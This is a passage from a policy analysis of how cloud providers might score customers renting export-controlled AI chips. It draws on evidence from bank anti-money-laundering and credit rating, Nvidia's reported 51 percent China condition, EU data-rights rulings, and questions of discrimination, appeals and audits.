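Banks have far more cases to learn from than cloud providers do. DNB's model was trained on 603 reported transactions, and the Italian score on tens of thousands of companies. A cloud provider might have ten confirmed customers of concern. If four of them had a D:5 parent, the true share among all such customers could plausibly be from 12 to 74 percent. If 4 percent of harmless customers had such a parent, the likelihood ratio could be from 3 to 18. With 600 cases and the same proportions, the ratio would be between about 9 and 11.

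Early results based on few cases can also be too optimistic. An earlier version of the Italian study, *A machine learning approach* (2024), reported wrongly flagging 10 percent of lawful companies and missing 19 percent of criminal ones, a ratio of about 8. In the later, larger test, the ratio was 2.9. On official lists from four provinces, the later model flagged 61 percent of companies under anti-mafia injunctions and 30 percent of approved public contractors, a ratio of about 2.

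Confirmed cases may also come too late to be useful. One of the best signals in Eddin and colleagues' test was closeness to accounts already known to be suspicious. It added 13.4 points if the bank learned immediately whether each account was suspicious, but at most 6.4 points if the bank learned a week later. The investigation of Megaspeed has lasted more than two years, so a cloud provider would often lack this kind of information.

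The bias in the known cloud cases would also carry over into any model trained on them. The model would treat Chinese connections as a predictor of concern, whether or not they are one among the customers nobody has examined. Banks face a similar problem when they train models on the cases their staff chose to report.

Customers would also adapt. DNB's model ran on old transactions, so nobody in the test could respond to it. If half the customers of concern who have a visible D:5 parent hid it, the share showing the signal would fall from 40 to 20 percent and the ratio would fall from 10 to 5. The provider might not notice, because it would only see fewer suspicious owners in its records.

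Few cloud customers rent thousands of advanced chips, so a provider's staff could examine a list of several hundred by hand, which a bank can't do with millions of alerts. Even a ratio of 3 would help staff decide which of those customers to examine first, and they could still examine the others.

The hardest thing to measure would be how many customers of concern a method misses. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that tested automatically closing its lowest-scoring alerts and had a separate team evaluate the ones the model closed. A cloud provider could similarly run enhanced checks on a random sample of customers it hadn't flagged. But in the example with 100,000 customers, the volume signal misses 40 customers of concern among nearly 96,000 unflagged ones, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. Government testers could instead open accounts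 with false ownership papers and record which method catches them, though this would only test tricks the testers had thought of.

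## Whether customers would be treated alike and told why

Even if a score picks the right customers more often than a chip count does, two similar companies may get different treatment under it, and neither may know why. Critics expect providers to disagree about the same customer, use their discretion to serve their own commercial interests, and keep their methods secret. Compute-only tiers and fixed conditions mostly avoid these problems, except when someone has to judge whether a customer has a hidden owner or whether to approve a license application.

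### One customer, two scores

Suppose two providers use the invented score sheet's grades and cut-offs but choose different weights. Provider A keeps the original weights. Provider B doesn't trust workload classifiers, so it gives more weight to ownership, compute volume and location. Both score the Singapore AI company with the Shenzhen investor. They also score a Chinese-owned animation studio in Shanghai that rents 60 chips, some of them export-controlled, for work that fits its stated purpose.

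| Signal | Weight at A | Weight at B | Singapore company's grade | Shanghai studio's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and state ties | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Compute volume | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Workload pattern | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Location | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Chip type | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Score at A** | | | 70: enhanced checks | 56: explanation |
| **Score at B** | | | 56: explanation | 66: enhanced checks |

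Neither provider is stricter in every respect. Each could defend its weights, because there are too few confirmed cases to tell which weights are better.

A and B could also disagree about a customer even if they used the same weights. If B adopted A's weights but its ownership database didn't list the Shenzhen fund, B would give the Singapore company a 1 for ownership and a total of 58 instead of 70.

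If A refuses the Singapore company after the enhanced checks, or takes too long over them, the company can apply to B, which will ask only for a written explanation. Over time, the customers that careful providers turn away would end up with the least careful one, which would also earn the most from them.

### How much professional raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. For 924 companies that all six had rated, the correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the correlation for credit ratings is 0.99.

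To find the source of the disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. Most of the disagreement, 56 percent, arose because the agencies measured the same topic in different ways. For example, one agency might judge a company's labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Another 38 percent arose because the agencies covered different topics, as when one counted lobbying and another ignored it. Different weights explained only 6 percent.

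If cloud providers' scores diverged for similar reasons, making every provider use the same weights would achieve little. ESG ratings may be unusually hard to align, since people disagree about what good performance is. Credit ratings agree more, partly because lenders know what counts as a default. "Customer of concern" seems closer to ESG performance than to default, because its meaning depends on which harm a government has in mind.

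Country ratings are directly relevant to the location signal. *Comparing Sovereign Debt Rating Consistency with Sovereign AML Rating Accuracy* (Littrell and O'Brien, 2019) examined ratings of 75 countries. The three main credit agencies' ratings of government debt correlated at about 0.98, while ratings of money laundering risk agreed much less. The US State Department's list of countries of concern even included a larger share of the countries in the better half of FATF's ratings for technical compliance (51 percent) than of those in the worse half (38 percent).

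This may be partly because a large financial center can have good laws and still attract a lot of dirty money. Littrell and O'Brien add that nobody measures how much laundering happens in each country, so nobody can tell which rating is right. A cloud provider that took its location grades from one of these lists could treat a customer quite differently from one that used the other.

Banks also rate the same company differently. Jacobson, Lindé and Roszbach (2005), in *Internal Ratings Systems, Implied Credit Risk*, cite an earlier comparison of 20 US banks by Mark Carey. The banks gave a borrower the same grade in 45 percent of cases and came within two grades of each other in 95 percent. Jacobson and colleagues studied two large Swedish banks that shared 2,880 business borrowers. The banks defined default identically and had exchanged knowledge about their models. Even so, loan portfolios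 that looked equally risky by their ratings implied considerably different losses.

*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large US banks' estimates of default risk on 659 loans, each held by at least two of the banks. The median estimate was a 0.36 percent chance of default within a year. About half the pairs of estimates for the same loan were within 0.17 percentage points of each other, but more than a tenth were over one point apart. For 93 of the loans, the banks disagreed about whether the borrower had put up collateral. Cloud providers could probably also disagree about matters of fact, such as who owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

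These studies concern credit risk. A comparison of the money laundering ratings that several banks give the same customer would be more relevant, but there doesn't seem to be a public one. McKinsey's *Flushing out the money launderers* calls such ratings "notoriously inaccurate" and describes banks wrongly rating thousands of low-risk customers as high risk. This is weak evidence because McKinsey sells consulting services.

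Supporters of scoring can reply that disagreement between providers isn't always an error. Firestone and Rezende note that banks may legitimately disagree about a loan and may manage it differently. Similarly, one cloud provider may have watched a customer for five years while another has seen only its application. Providers are also most likely to reach different decisions about customers near a cut-off, where the right answer is unclear.

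### Making providers agree

A common list of factors would stop providers from counting different things, but it would also have to define each factor closely to reduce disagreement about measurement. "Ownership" might mean the total share that owners in D:5 countries hold, directly or through other companies, on a given date, with a set grade for shares nobody can trace. Berg and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators harmonize what companies disclose and set common categories. However, each definition makes a score more like a set of fixed conditions, and a provider that can use only the listed factors can't respond to a trick that nobody foresaw.

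To test whether the definitions work, a regulator could send every provider the same 50 invented customer files and compare the grades. Bank regulators already do something similar. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) describes an American program that has collected several banks' estimates for the same large loans since 2009. It also cites a British exercise based on a hypothetical set of loans.

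Plosser and Santos warn that banks that expect a comparison may report what they think the others will report instead of what they believe. Cloud providers could likewise learn to agree on the test files while disagreeing about real customers. The regulator could reduce this problem by submitting some of the test files as ordinary applications.

Providers could also tell each other which customers they refuse, as banks that process card payments already do with merchants. When a bank drops a shop for fraud or rule-breaking, it adds the shop to a list run by Mastercard, where other banks can see the entry for five years. A similar list for cloud customers would make it harder for the Singapore company to move from A to B. It would also spread one provider's mistake to all the others, and competing providers could use it to jointly shut a customer out of the market. Sharing the facts behind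 a refusal, such as a forged share register, seems safer than sharing the refusal, because the next provider can check them.

Finally, a government could issue the score. Officials have intelligence that no provider has, and every provider would get the same answer. The Entity List already works a little like this, with only two possible grades. However, a single score also removes the second opinion that a wrongly refused customer could otherwise seek. Suppose each provider refuses 5 percent of harmless customers and accepts 20 percent of customers of concern, and the providers' mistakes are unrelated. For customers that apply to three providers:

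Harmless customer refused by all three: 0.05³ ≈ 0.01 percent

Customer of concern accepted by at least one: 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent

If all three providers used one government score with the same error rates, it would shut out 5 percent of harmless customers and miss 20 percent of customers of concern. It would stop far more customers of concern than separate judgments would, but it would also shut out 500 of every 10,000 harmless customers, compared with about one when providers judge separately. The real difference would be smaller, because providers would often make the same mistakes as each other. The trade-off seems acceptable if a bad score leads only to enhanced checks, but if it leads to a refusal, harmless customers need some way to appeal.

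Other countries might not trust an American score. Allison and Triolo predicted in 2024 that even allies could be wary if the US government could order a cloud company to cut off customers without making clear how it decides. They suggested that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed criteria. Cloud companies would confirm that a customer had reported but wouldn't routinely send the customer's details to the US government. Getting China to take part would be the hardest step, and without China the arrangement would leave out the customers American officials worry about most.

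### What providers gain and what they fear

A provider that cares only about money would treat equally risky customers differently. Suppose one customer brings in $10 million of profit a year and another brings in $5,000, and the provider thinks each has a 1 percent chance of being of concern. If serving a customer of concern would cost $300 million in penalties and lost chip supplies, the expected cost is $3 million for either customer. The provider would keep the large customer and drop the small one. Even if it ignored the penalty, a $10,000 enhanced check would make the small customer unprofitable. The customer with the most compute would get the benefit of the doubt, which is the reverse of what a regulator would want.

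Evidence from banking suggests that lenders judge risk more leniently when they benefit financially. Plosser and Santos compared the default estimates that 15 banks reported for shared loans between 2010 and 2013. A bank that reports lower risk can hold less capital against a loan, and banks short of capital tended to report lower risk than other banks did for the same loan. The estimated default probabilities differed by as much as one percentage point.

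The pattern was stronger for large loans and for private companies, where a bank has more room for judgment. It also remained after the researchers allowed for each bank's usual attitude to risk, so it is less likely to be explained by some banks being more relaxed than others. For cloud providers, this suggests watching for generous grades on signals that outsiders can't easily check, such as hidden control or an unclear workload.

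Fear of penalties can lead a firm to drop whole classes of customers, a practice known as de-risking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), a US bank regulator, reported in preliminary findings from a review of large banks that between 2020 and 2023 the banks had public and nonpublic policies restricting certain industries' access to banking. Bloomberg Law's *Nine Large US Banks Engaged in Debanking Practices, OCC Says* (2025) lists the nine banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup.

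These findings need some care because the OCC counts extra reviews and approvals as restrictions, so a bank could appear in the findings without having refused anyone. By that definition, a cloud provider that ran enhanced checks on every Chinese customer would be restricting them too. The findings also match President Trump's political complaint about "debanking". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review of Large Banks* (2025) notes that the OCC didn't look into whether it and other agencies had pressed banks to limit access.

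That history matters for cloud providers because one government may punish them for serving a group and a later one may punish them for refusing it. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* describes banks as at risk of suffering later for following today's requirements.

A regulator could give providers less reason to refuse customers by promising not to punish a provider that followed a set procedure and recorded its reasons, even if the customer turned out to be a front. To guard against leniency, the provider could keep its sales staff out of the decision, and inspectors could review a sample of acceptances. They could also sample refusals, because if they reviewed only acceptances, refusing a customer would always be safer for the provider.

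Discretion lets staff distinguish between customers with the same score. The invented score sheet gives 48 points to both a US university with 3,000 chips and a front company with a hidden owner in Shenzhen. A staff member who knows the university can approve it after a phone call, while a rule with no room for judgment would treat the two alike.

### Nvidia's 51 percent condition

A supplier can also use its discretion to set rules for a whole industry. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms. Five people described the condition, which Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed on orally (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). It applies only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, and said that American AI infrastructure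 has to win worldwide.

InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026) adds that the condition covers clouds everywhere, not only in Asia, and that the same sales and regional teams enforce it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that cloud companies therefore have to work out what share of their business is Chinese. The press accounts don't define a Chinese customer, so the Singapore company with a Shenzhen investor might count as Chinese at one cloud and not at another.

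It is also unclear what the 51 percent measures. Most accounts refer to services sold, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls it a revenue threshold. The difference could decide whether a cloud complies. Suppose a cloud rents 4,500 chips to Chinese firms at $4 an hour and 5,500 to others at $3:

Chinese share of chips: 4,500 ÷ 10,000 = 45 percent

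Chinese share of revenue: 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 16,500) ≈ 52 percent

The cloud meets the condition if Nvidia counts chips and breaks it if Nvidia counts revenue.

Under either measure, the condition is a poor guide to risk. It would allow a cloud with 40,000 B200s to rent 19,600 of them to a single Chinese developer, almost 60 times the remote access rule's threshold. It would also stop a cloud with 300 B200s from renting 200 to Chinese animation studios, even though its whole stock is below that threshold. Whether a Chinese customer gets chips depends partly on how many non-Chinese customers its provider has, which the customer can't control.

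Nvidia can act faster than a government, and it has good reason to be cautious while Washington is tightening its rules. A company is also normally free to choose its customers. But for a cloud that can't easily buy comparable chips elsewhere, Nvidia's condition has much the same effect as a law. The public can read and comment on the remote access rule, while a customer that loses its chips because of Nvidia's condition has no text to read and nobody obvious to complain to. Asked about the report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment", according to Stan.

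### Secret scores and European data rights

Secret scoring creates a similar problem for customers of a single provider. A company that doesn't know why it scored 70 can't point out that the provider has confused its investor with another fund of the same name. But if the provider published every weight, a front company could work out which facts to disguise.

EU law has dealt with this conflict mainly in consumer credit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to review it, and can contest it. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

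In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, a company that sold risk scores to cloud providers couldn't avoid the law on automated decisions just because the provider formally made the decision.

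In February 2025, the court held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a woman scored by an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month after the check. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

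The second ruling offers a sensible compromise for cloud scores, but the GDPR protects living people, not companies. The Singapore company couldn't use these rights to challenge its score, and neither could most customers that rent hundreds of AI chips. A researcher who rents chips in her own name could use them. The founder of a company could ask what personal data a provider holds about him, but it is much less certain that he could demand an explanation of his company's score. The limits on automated decisions also don't apply if a provider's staff genuinely make the decision, and governments can restrict data rights for national security.

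American credit law is a more useful model because it covers businesses. If a lender turns down a company with revenue of more than $1 million, the company has 60 days to ask in writing for the reasons. The lender must then give specific reasons and can't just say that the company's score was too low. A cloud regulator could adopt a similar rule without extending privacy law to companies.

### Location, ownership and national origin

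Location and ownership can also be proxies for the national origin of the people who run a company. A provider that adds points for a Chinese parent company will mostly add them to companies run by Chinese people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the harm the provider is trying to detect.

The security argument for using these signals is that a government may have legal power over the company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A company in Shenzhen might therefore be unable to refuse a state request for its model, even if its founders wanted to.

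That argument justifies asking where a company and its parent have their headquarters, but not giving points for a birthplace, a surname or a decades-old degree. It applies to a Shenzhen company just as much when its founder is German, and hardly at all to a Toronto company whose founder left Shenzhen as a child. Current citizenship is a harder case, since a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, especially if their families still live in the country.

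US export rules already make part of this distinction. When a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, the Commerce Department considers the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, not where they were born. Companies can go further than the rules require. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over export compliance checks in which it had required permanent US residents to provide foreign passports before they could start work.

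Discrimination law gives cloud customers only partial protection. A US civil rights statute from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in contracts, and the Supreme Court has read it to cover ancestry, but it probably doesn't forbid a rule based on where a company is headquartered. EU rules against ethnic discrimination in goods and services don't cover differences in treatment based on nationality. A provider that applies a government's headquarters test is therefore fairly safe legally. Inventing its own test of how Chinese a customer seems is legally riskier and harder to justify on security grounds.

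A scoring model could discriminate by origin even if its data didn't include anyone's origin. It might rate customers as riskier for paying through certain banks or writing support requests in Chinese, because these were common among past cases of concern. Removing such signals might reduce accuracy only slightly, just as location added little to the accuracy of the Bank of Italy's score.

### Reasons, appeals and audits

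Providers could give customers useful reasons without revealing the weights. The provider might tell the Singapore company that its chips appear to be training a model, although it described its work as a chatbot. The company could then explain what it was doing or correct a mistake. A dishonest customer would also learn what raised its score, but some facts are hard to change. If the Shenzhen fund really sold its stake after learning that the stake raised the score, the provider would have less reason to worry.

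Sometimes even a short reason would reveal too much. US law bars banks from telling customers that they have reported them as suspicious, since a launderer who was warned could move the money. A cloud provider that told a smuggling ring it had noticed three linked accounts would create the same problem. The government could ask a provider to withhold its reasons during an investigation, preferably with a time limit so that secrecy didn't become the default.

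Customers who are refused service need a way to appeal as well as a reason. They could appeal first to staff who had no part in the original decision, and then to an outside body that could see the confidential evidence, as a court can under the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling. The process would have to be quick, because a startup that wins its appeal after eight months may have run out of money, and the provider will have rented the chips to someone else. For customers who face only an enhanced check, a chance to correct the facts is probably enough.

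An appeal process can be weighted against the company appealing, as it is for the US Entity List. A listed company can ask a committee of US government departments to remove it. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. This may suit a list of suspected military suppliers, but it would be harsh on a company flagged by an automatic score.

Individual appeals can't show whether a provider treats similar customers alike, because each customer sees only its own case. An outside auditor could compare many cases by submitting pairs of invented files that differ only in the founder's birthplace and checking whether the scores match. It could also check how often staff lower the scores of the ten largest customers compared with everyone else's, which might reveal the kind of bias that Plosser and Santos found in banks.

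Audits would be expensive for a small cloud with a few hundred chips, and an auditor that depends on the provider for its fees may be reluctant to criticize it. A regulator could choose the auditors and share the cost among providers. The auditors would also need written criteria and a record of each decision. Auditors checking a condition like Nvidia's, which its sales staff reportedly passed on by word of mouth, would have to rely on what people remembered.
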